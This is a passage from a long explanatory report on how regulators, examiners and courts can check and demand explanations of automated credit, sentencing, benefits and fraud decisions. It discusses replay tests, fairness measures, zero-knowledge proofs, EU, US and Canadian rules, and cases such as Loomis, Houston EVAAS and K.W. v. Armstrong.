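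Training data and records of how people use a system can explain what the model alone can't. The parameters of the pneumonia model showed that asthma lowered the predicted risk, but only someone who knew about the hospitals' intensive care could say why.

Companies object that inspectors could leak their models, and Casper and colleagues describe several safeguards against this. Auditors can test a model remotely on the company's servers without copying its parameters, or work in a secure room on the company's premises, as nuclear inspectors do. Contracts can impose penalties for leaks, as in financial auditing. The researchers also want every audit report to state what access the auditor had. Without this information, a reader can't tell a thorough inspection from a review of the company's own paperwork.

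### Checks that need no explanation

The simplest check is to replay logged decisions. The examiner feeds the stored inputs to the stored version of the model and compares the result with the logged one. Boosted trees should give the same result every time. Language models often don't, even when developers switch off random word choice, because the server's workload can affect how it rounds numbers. In 2025 Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a large open model 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. After they changed the software, all 1,000 answers were identical, so a regulator could reasonably ask for repeatable results.

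Suppose an examiner draws 1,000 decisions at random from the 200,000 in the log of Dana's bank, and all of them replay without a mismatch. If the true mismatch rate is p, the chance of this happening is

(1 − p)^1000

This chance is 5% when p is about 0.003, so the examiner can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.3%. That would still allow almost 600 mismatches in the whole log. Lowering the limit to 0.01% would take about 30,000 replays. With boosted trees, a replay takes so little computing that the examiner might as well replay all 200,000.

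Even a perfect replay would not reveal Dana's problem, because the model would receive "seven months" again and produce the same 9.4% estimate. The test also can't detect decisions that the bank left out of the log, or show that the model is accurate or lawful. A small overall rate of mismatches can hide a serious local problem. If the bank had used a different model for all 500 applicants from one town, a random sample of 1,000 would have about an 8% chance of including none of them. The examiner should therefore sample separately from groups that the bank might have treated differently.

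An examiner can change one input at a time to see what the model responds to, using far more cases than the 50 queries Stewart suggests for an individual. For example, the examiner might change only the recorded sex on 10,000 real applications and find that 150 decisions change, 120 of them against women and 30 against men. With a language model, the examiner should first run the unchanged applications twice to see how many decisions change by chance. Other inputs can stand in for sex, so the examiner also needs to compare results for women and men.

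The results of such comparisons depend on which error rate the examiner chooses. In a hypothetical trial, a lender gives loans to 1,000 people in each of two groups and records which of them its model would have refused.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers who default | 100 | 200 |
| Defaulters the model would have refused | 60 | 120 |
| Good borrowers the model would have refused | 60 of 900 (6.7%) | 120 of 800 (15%) |

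Suppose a lending model catches 60% of defaulters in both groups A and B, and half of the people it would refuse in each group really would default. Good borrowers in group B can still be more than twice as likely to be refused. Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that an imperfect model cannot equalise all three measures if the groups default at different rates. The same model can therefore pass one fairness test and fail another, so a report that a model passed means little unless the report names the measure. In the United States, lenders generally may not ask about race except for mortgages, so analysts often have to estimate it from surnames and addresses.

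The last check compares predictions with outcomes. If a lender's model gives 2,000 borrowers a 6% risk of default each, about 120 should default. Chance alone would typically move that number by about 11, so 170 defaults would show that the model underestimates the risk for these borrowers. The bank can't check Dana's 9.4% this way, because it refuses everyone with an estimate that high. It could approve a small random sample of such applicants and accept some losses, but the results would take a year or more, and by then it might have replaced the model.

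### Proving which model made a decision

A replay requires someone to see the model or at least run it. Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed a way around this in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), which would let organisations prove, without publishing their rules, that they fixed them in advance and apply the same ones to everyone.

The bank first commits to its model. It combines the model file, M, with a secret random number, r, and calculates a short fingerprint

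c = H(M, r)

H is a hash function, a calculation that is easy to perform but practically impossible to reverse. The bank publishes c, the model's fingerprint, before it makes any decisions. Nobody can work out the model from c, and the bank can't later swap in another model, because that model would have a different fingerprint.

When the bank refuses Dana, it adds a zero-knowledge proof. This is a file that convinces her that the bank knows some M and r for which

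c = H(M, r) and M(x) = y

where x is her data and y is her result. She learns nothing else about M. To produce the proof, the bank's software turns the whole calculation into a long list of equations and answers random checks on them. If any step were false, the proof would almost certainly fail.

Dana would then know that the bank had applied its declared model to the data it held, and had not made up a score after she complained. But the proof would still be valid if the employment date were wrong or the model were discriminatory. The same technique can prove other facts about a hidden model, such as its accuracy on a given dataset, if someone specifies them in advance.

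The time a proof takes depends mainly on the size of the model. In 2020 Jiaheng Zhang and colleagues took 250 seconds to prove how accurately a decision tree with 1,029 nodes classified 5,000 cases. If the time grows in proportion, proving one decision by 1,000 such trees would take about 50 seconds, plus the time needed to commit to the larger model. That is fast enough for a lender to use on disputed decisions. A 2024 paper on a system called zkLLM reported that it could prove a single run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. The largest openly available models have about a trillion parameters, so a proof at the same rate would take up to 19 hours. It could take less, because many of these models use only a fraction of their parameters for each word and newer proof systems are faster. The proof also covers a version of the model that uses rounded numbers,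 so the lender would have to make its decisions with that version.

A bank supervisor that can legally see the model can check it without zero-knowledge proofs. The bank could send the supervisor a fingerprint of the model each time the model changes. Years later, an examiner could check that the file matches the fingerprint and replay the decision, which would take almost no effort. Zero-knowledge proofs are more useful to people who will never get access to the model, such as Dana or a consumer group.

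### What European authorities can demand

Article 74 of the AI Act gives national supervisors full access, including remote access where appropriate, to the documentation of high-risk systems and the data providers used to train and test them. For systems that banks use in lending, the supervisor is normally the financial regulator. A supervisor can see the source code only if it needs the code to check whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and only after tests based on the data and documentation have proved insufficient.

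Article 74 does not mention the model's parameters, which is strange because the source code of a boosted-tree model may be a few hundred lines that reveal almost nothing about how it scores people. Another part of the Act lets outside certification bodies see the parameters as a last resort, but providers of credit-scoring systems assess their own products, so no such body is involved. A supervisor could argue that its general powers over products, which include access to embedded software, also cover the parameters.

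The Act also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and deployers must usually keep the logs for at least six months. Banks instead follow the rules for financial records. The Act specifies what a log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, so a credit-scoring log could comply without recording everything an examiner would need to replay a decision. The requirements for technical documentation are more detailed. It must cover the system's general logic, main design choices and test results, among other things, and providers must keep it for ten years.

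Article 74 has applied since August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties to keep logs and write documentation to December 2027. Until then, supervisors have a right to access records that the Act doesn't require anyone to create. But the GDPR already lets data protection authorities demand any information they need from an organisation, so one of them could ask Dana's bank to replay her application today.

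### What US bank examiners look for

American bank examiners have broad legal access to a bank's records, so access matters less than what they expect to find there. From 2011, the main guide to those expectations was a Federal Reserve document known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the three federal banking agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which they expect to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

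The new guidance describes most of the checks above. Banks should test a model on later data, compare its predictions with outcomes, and have independent experts challenge it. To assess a model's design, they can use interpretability measures or compare it with other models if its theory is hard to evaluate. But the agencies won't criticise a bank merely for ignoring the guidance, and can act only if poor management of a model breaks the law or makes the bank unsafe. The consultancy Protiviti (2026) notes that examiners could criticise a bank for not complying with the 2011 guidance. That guidance also called for documentation detailed enough for an outsider to understand how a model works, while the new version only describes how documentation can help the bank.

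SR 26-2 applies to boosted trees and ordinary neural networks. It leaves out generative AI, such as language models, and agentic AI, which takes actions by itself, because the agencies consider both too new and fast-changing. The guidance also excludes fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them. If a bank uses a language model to extract facts from a loan application and a fixed rule to make the decision, the guidance covers neither part, although a mistake in either could lead the bank to wrongly deny someone a loan. The bank is supposed to choose suitable controls itself.

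The American Banker opinion article *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that the old framework did not fit language models but objects to removing it without a replacement. The agencies planned to ask for comments on banks' use of AI, according to *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin. Goodwin also reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had named a lack of explainability as one of the main difficulties with advanced AI.

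The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with Bulletin 2026-54, which introduces a framework for its examiners. The bulletin follows the administration in calling AI "super intelligence", which here covers credit models as well as chatbots. The framework lists credit decisions among the uses examiners may review, but mainly concerns generative and agentic systems (OCC, 2026). It advises examiners to consider the consequences of failure and the degree of human oversight more than a system's sophistication, so a simple program that can move money may need tighter control than an advanced one that drafts memos.

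Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists explainability among the factors that a bank may consider under the OCC's framework when it rates a system's risk, along with customer impact and whether a decision can be reversed. According to the article, the framework's compliance section warns that complexity and opacity may make it harder to explain an outcome or notice a breach, and that banks' legal duties stay the same. A bank that refuses credit therefore still owes the applicant its reasons, but the framework sets no standard for how faithful they must be, and it sets no binding standards of any kind. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against the framework.

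Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, thinks the OCC's AI guidance for banks leaves borrowers unprotected. Its director of AI, Evan LeFlore, asks how a bank can call its processes credible if it can't explain why a model refused someone (*Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026). The group wants a guaranteed explanation for every refusal that involves AI, and independent audits of lending models. US law already guarantees reasons for refusals, so the audits would change more, because an auditor could check whether those reasons are true.

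Better Markets' other complaints are partly right. Phillip Basil, another of its directors, says the framework overlooks the principle that boards and senior managers are responsible for a bank's risks. The framework does discuss their role, but only as something they "may" take on. Basil also finds the framework inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk. The text supports this criticism. It tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate risk and says banks need no separate limit on it, but then suggests that boards may set one.

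Two other changes may matter more than the framework. The OCC no longer looks for disparate impact in its fair-lending examinations, according to FindKnowDo's *OCC Drops "Disparate Impact" Oversight*, so its examiners have less reason to compare results between groups. Regulators have also made it harder for examiners to criticise banks formally. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to reverse this. The request concerns cybersecurity, but an examiner who finds a misleading explanation tool would face the same limits.

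### Canada's rules and the BIS proposal

Canada has chosen a broader approach. Guideline E-23, from the country's financial regulator OSFI, takes effect on 1 May 2027 for federally regulated banks and insurers of every size. It covers AI and machine learning models, with no exception for language models. Institutions must keep a list of their models, rate the risk of each one, and validate and monitor it accordingly, even if they bought it from someone else. E-23 treats poor explainability as a risk to manage and does not ban opaque models. Friesen (2026) therefore overstates the requirement a little in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how*, which describes banks and insurers as having less than a year to prove how their AI makes decisions.

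In a Bank for International Settlements paper, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues observe that existing rules on model risk often require explainability only indirectly, and that some advanced models could not meet a strict reading of them. They suggest that regulators could accept a less explainable model if it performs better and the bank adds safeguards, such as closer monitoring and human oversight. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, regulators could restrict opaque models to certain uses or limit how much those models can lower the requirement.

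This makes sense for capital, where the supervisor sees the results and the bank's shareholders bear part of the loss. It is less convincing for loan refusals, because better average performance doesn't help someone whose file contains an error. Energy Risk's *Former regulator urges new approach to AI explainability* reports a related proposal from Michael Hsu, a former acting head of the OCC, that banks and regulators focus on a language model's decisions when trying to explain it.

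### When the provider holds the evidence

All these checks assume that whoever must answer for a decision has the records. Often the deployer must explain the decision, but the provider holds the model, its training data and its update history. According to Piernot's *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, companies that connect to an outside AI service typically log inputs and outputs, but often not the model version, the full instructions, the documents the system retrieved or the cut-off that turned its output into a decision. The provider may also update the model without the company noticing, so a bank that tested a system in spring may be using a different one by autumn.

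Suppose Dana's bank bought its scoring through such a service. When she complains eight months later, the bank sends her details to the service again and gets 7.1%, which would have been enough for the loan. The bank can't determine whether the provider has corrected her employment date, retrained the model or changed how it handles missing data, so it can't honestly tell her why it refused her.

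The law closes this gap only in part. SR 26-2 accepts that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methods, and expects the bank to learn what it can about the model and check its results. A bank can test whether a bought model works by comparing its predictions with outcomes, but that won't reveal the reasons for the decision about Dana. In Europe, supervisors can go directly to the provider under Article 74 of the AI Act, while Dana's right under Article 86 is only against the bank. The Act's postponed rules will help deployers interpret a system's output and require providers to have written agreements with their own suppliers.

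Until then, the contract is the bank's best protection. It should require the provider to label every result with a model version, announce changes in advance and keep old versions available for replay. It should also allow the bank's regulator to inspect the system at the provider. US lenders must generally keep application records for 25 months, which would be a reasonable minimum for old model versions too. A large bank can probably insist on these terms. A small lender that uses a standard service from a large AI company may have to accept whatever the company offers. If those terms fall short, the lender could use the service to summarise documents but not to decide who gets a loan.

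## What have courts done when they could not see how a decision was made?

A court can order an AI provider to hand over evidence, whereas a small lender may have to accept whatever terms the provider offers. A court can also stop an organisation from acting on results that nobody can check, or decide that the affected person has already seen enough information. Most of the leading US cases concern public bodies. The constitutional right to due process, meaning a fair procedure before someone loses their liberty, job or benefits, binds the state but not private lenders.

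### A secret score in a criminal sentence

Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with COMPAS scores that put him at high risk of reoffending on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record and the scores, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five under supervision.

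The developer, Northpointe, treated its method as a trade secret. Its user guide gives the violence score as a weighted sum of five items, such as age at first arrest, but leaves out the weights. Loomis could see 21 questions about his record and the answers, including that police had arrested him 12 times. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted that he couldn't examine the calculation. The judges thought it was enough that he could check the answers and argue that other facts made the scores wrong.

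This gave him some protection against factual errors, but he had no way to show that the program gave a correct answer too much weight. The two sides disagreed about how it used his sex. Loomis thought that being a man raised his score, while the state thought the program only compared him with other men.

The court did restrict the use of the scores. Judges may not use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. Every report must also include a warning to the judge that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups and not individuals, and that nobody had yet validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population.

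Loomis's judge had cited the scores when ruling out probation, which seems very close to the forbidden use. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let the sentence stand because the judge later said it would have been the same without them, which is weak reassurance given how poorly people know their own motives. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but complained that the lawyers could answer few questions about how COMPAS worked. She wrote that "the court needed all the help it could get," yet it had rejected Northpointe's request to file a brief. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, so courts elsewhere remain free to disagree.

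### Teachers' scores that nobody could recalculate

From 2011 the Houston school district rated many teachers partly on how much their pupils' test results improved compared with the state average. The software company SAS calculated the scores with a program called EVAAS. It divided each teacher's score by its standard error, a measure of how far the score might vary by chance, and a result below −2 put the teacher in the lowest category. The district aimed to remove at least 85% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

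SAS kept the program secret from both the teachers and the district (Education Week, 2017), and the district never checked the results. The teachers' expert saw far more of the code than any teacher could, but still couldn't reproduce the scores. The district admitted that mistakes could happen but would not correct one promptly, because it would have to pay for a new analysis of every teacher, which might change everyone else's score.

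In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal district judge in Texas compared the teachers to two air traffic controllers dismissed for drug use after a laboratory destroyed their urine samples. An appeals court had ruled that the controllers were entitled to arrange their own tests of the samples, and that a general description of the laboratory's methods was not enough. The Houston judge thought teachers similarly needed a way to verify their scores, but did not order SAS, the company that calculated them, to reveal its trade secrets. The judge wrote that if a public body can't use a secret program fairly, the remedy is to overturn the policy.

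The court allowed the claim about procedure to go to trial but rejected the teachers' other claims, including that EVAAS was too unreliable to be a rational way of judging teachers. The constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". Teachers could therefore insist on checking whether SAS had calculated their scores correctly, but could not demand a better measure of teaching.

The case was settled before trial. According to the American Federation of Teachers' *Federal Suit Settlement*, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not independently test or challenge, and to pay $237,000 in legal costs. The local union's president said this ended such dismissals in practice, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet that standard.

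### Cuts to home care

Idaho uses software to set annual budgets for the care of adults with developmental disabilities who live at home or in the community. When the state cut many of these budgets in 2011, it refused to disclose the formula and called its reasons for the cuts "trade secrets", according to *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a case page by the ACLU of Idaho, which represented the recipients. The recipients sued in January 2012. By March, both sides had agreed to an injunction that restored the plaintiffs' services and gave recipients and the public access to the formula (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, *K.W. v. Armstrong*).

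The formula was a spreadsheet. For one woman, it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and adjusted for her other needs. The arithmetic was easy to follow, but the figures came from very poor data. According to the court's 2016 decision in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the state could use only 733 of the 3,512 records it started with. Some of the rejected records contained absurd values, including a budget of $24 million.

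State officials estimated that the tool gave up to 15% of people too little. Before the state abolished human reconsideration, its staff had raised 62% of the budgets they reviewed. The court found the tool so unreliable that it violated due process. It told the state to work with the recipients' lawyers on a plan to improve the tool and test it regularly. The court also required the state to find each person a competent helper before confirming a cut, since almost 39% had no legal guardian or conservator and many could not read the notices.

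The state also barred people from using the assessment booklet at appeal hearings, because its publisher wanted to keep the questions confidential. A few points on the assessment could change a person's budget by thousands of dollars. The court ordered the state to allow the relevant pages into hearings and suggested protective orders to stop people from sharing them.

Replacing the tool has taken much longer than exposing it. In January 2017 the court approved a settlement in which the state promised a new one, according to the court's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025). The new tool was planned to start in June 2022, according to a document from the Idaho Legislature (2026), but the recipients' lawyers raised new concerns that spring. The state then tried to keep the manual for its new assessment secret, which a magistrate judge said "defies logic", the ACLU of Idaho reported. The court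 later refused to reconsider, according to the group's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025). In 2024 the court appointed a special master, an outsider who helps carry out its orders, but the new system was still not in place in late 2025.

Arkansas made a similar change in 2016, when software replaced nurses in deciding how many hours of home care a disabled person needed. The software sorted people into groups based on their answers to an assessment. Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Lawsuits revealed that the software left out problems related to diabetes and handled cerebral palsy incorrectly. These errors affected hundreds of people. In 2018 a state judge struck down the scheme because Arkansas had not properly notified the public before adopting it. The judge did not have to decide whether the software worked well,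 and the state introduced a different method the next year.

### Fraud scores and drivers in the Netherlands

The Dutch government's SyRI system combined records from different agencies to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The government wouldn't disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people could adapt their behaviour to avoid detection. It also did not tell people that SyRI had analysed their data. In court, the government played down how sophisticated the system was, but the District Court of The Hague said it could not assess this claim without seeing the model.

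In February 2020 the Dutch court ruled that the law behind SyRI breached the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, partly because nobody could verify how the system worked. The government did not appeal. The Dutch judges knew even less about SyRI than the Wisconsin judges knew about COMPAS, but they counted this against the government. One reason for the difference is that the Wisconsin judges were reviewing one defendant's sentence, which also rested on other reasons, while the Dutch judges were reviewing an entire scheme.

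The GDPR gives people similar protection against companies. In April 2023, on the same day that it ruled on Uber's fraud checks, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber to explain how its automated systems set pay and allocated rides. It also ordered Ola, a rival, to explain how it automatically generated drivers' fraud scores and earnings profiles. The court rejected both companies' argument that trade secrets justified withholding the explanations. But later that year, another court found that Uber still owed two drivers a proper explanation and had run up €584,000 in penalties.

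### Secret formulas and complicated programs

In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court dealt with a program that was both secret and hard to read. Prosecutors wanted to use TrueAllele, which analyses DNA from several people mixed together, to link Corey Pickett to a gun. Its main result is a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(DNA data | suspect contributed) / P(DNA data | suspect did not contribute)

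A ratio of 1,000 means the data are 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed than if they did not. To calculate it, the program tries huge numbers of possible DNA combinations, using about 170,000 lines of code. The developer offered to let a defence expert read the code under strict conditions, including a ban on any notes except handwritten ones and liability of $1 million for a leak.

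The appeals court ordered the prosecution to provide the code under a more reasonable protective order, before the trial judge decided whether to admit the evidence. It did not accept published tests as a substitute for independent review. It noted that coding errors in STRmix, a rival program, had affected results in 60 criminal cases in Australia.

The systems in these cases varied widely in how hard they were to read:

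| System | What people could not see | How hard it was to read |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | The weights | Probably easy, at least for the violence score |
| EVAAS | The code and other pupils' results | Hard, with many layers of statistics |
| Idaho's budget tool | The formula, until the injunction | Easy |
| Arkansas's care software | How answers led to a number of hours | Manageable for an expert |
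| SyRI | The model and its indicators | Unknown |
| Uber's and Ola's systems | The main factors behind decisions | Unknown |
| TrueAllele | The code | Hard |

The failures in Idaho and Arkansas came from bad data and coding mistakes, which people found without SHAP or similar methods once they could examine the systems. That is encouraging for cases about simple formulas, but it is little evidence of how a court would cope with a large neural network.

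### What courts can order

A protective order lets the other side examine secret material without publishing it. This works well for a spreadsheet, which a recipient's lawyer can read in an afternoon, but is much less useful for 170,000 lines of code unless the defendant can afford an expert.

A judge can instead examine the material privately, as the CJEU allows when a company claims a trade secret. This protects the secret better, but the affected person can't point out mistakes, and the judge may not recognise them. Abrahamson's complaint about COMPAS suggests many judges would need help. A court can appoint its own expert, as the Vienna court did in CK's case, so the affected person doesn't have to find one, but the expert still needs enough access to test the system.

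If a court shifts the burden of proof, the affected person does not need to see how the decision was made. In *Danfoss*, a Danish case from 1989, women could not tell why they earned less than men because the employer's pay system was completely opaque. The CJEU held that if they showed lower average pay for women across a fairly large number of employees, the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate. This gives the party holding the evidence a reason to produce it. Loomis faced the opposite rule and had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the judge had relied on an improper factor.

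The approach requires figures about a group, which one rejected applicant rarely has, but joint claims can help. One man blamed Workday's hiring software for his rejections and sued for age discrimination. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed him to invite other applicants aged 40 or over to join the case. The judge did not decide whether the software discriminates.

Striking down a scheme, as the Dutch court did, protects everyone at once without revealing trade secrets. But it removes whatever was useful about the system, and the replacement may be no better. This remedy suits systems that the organisation using them can't explain or check, such as EVAAS in Houston. Disclosure is a sensible first step for a readable formula like Idaho's.

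### Proposed Rule 707

US courts have a separate problem when someone offers an AI system's output as evidence at trial. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an expert's opinion must rest on sufficient data and reliable methods, including any AI the expert used. But a police officer who doesn't know how a face recognition program works might report its result. A proposed Rule 707 would require anyone offering AI output in this way to show that the output meets the same standard.

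The rule is not in force and won't be soon. The committee responsible published a draft in August 2025, then decided in May 2026 to revise it and study it further (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). The new draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its result, but would let judges accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. It would also require advance notice to the other side.

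The committee's parent body agreed in June to hold the rule back, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule is needed, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

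The law professor Jeffrey Bellin proposes using the hearsay rule instead, in an article abstracted in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026). Witnesses generally can't testify about what another person told them, and Bellin would extend this rule to AI output, with exceptions for output that courts should hear. Furman reports that the committee considers hearsay law a poor fit, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program. Either approach could keep out an officer's account of a chatbot's output. Neither would have helped Loomis, because the ordinary rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing.

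### How much access is enough?

The Houston and New Jersey rulings support the view that people need access to the system, or at least a way to test its result independently. The Wisconsin ruling supports the opposite view, that a human decision-maker who knows a tool's limits is enough protection. Some commenters on Rule 707 similarly argued that unbiased validation tests could show, without an expert, that AI evidence is reliable.

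Validation tests are the best evidence of how well a system works in general, and reading the code can't replace them. But judges may struggle to interpret the results. The Wisconsin Supreme Court cited a New York study that found COMPAS satisfactory and a 2007 California study that found little evidence for it, then said it was in no position to evaluate the research. Tests of average performance can also miss an error that affects a few people, such as those with diabetes in Arkansas.

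A human decision-maker can catch such errors only with relevant information and the power to act on it. Idaho's staff had both when they raised 62% of the budgets they reviewed. The judge in Loomis's case could ignore the scores but couldn't tell whether they were wrong.

Access to code has limits too, since the teachers' expert in Houston saw a lot of it and still could not reproduce a score. A right to the data behind a result and to an independent way to rerun the calculation is more useful. That would usually be enough for a benefit cut or a dismissal. When a result could help convict someone, the defence should also get the code, because rerunning a faulty program may only repeat the fault.

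### When the court uses AI

Courts have begun to use AI in their own work. On 24 November 2026 the Illinois Supreme Court (2026) announced an 18-member committee to study the safe use of AI in courts and recommend safeguards. The announcement mentions accuracy, fairness and confidentiality, but not what courts should explain to the people in a case.

In *Comparing the right to an explanation of judicial AI by function*, Metikoš, Iglesias Keller and colleagues (2026) argue that how much explanation is needed should depend on what the AI does. A program that schedules hearings needs much less explanation than one that assesses evidence or suggests a sentence. They compared the EU, Brazil and China and found that due process offers a broad basis for a right to an explanation, but doesn't settle when that right applies or what it includes. Data protection and AI laws are more explicit, but often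 exclude the uses that most affect the outcome.

Judges normally give written reasons, which a higher court can review. Review helps less if a language model summarised the evidence and left something out, because the judge's reasons might look complete and the losing side might never learn that the summary existed. Courts could avoid much of this problem by letting both sides see and correct the summary before the judge decides.
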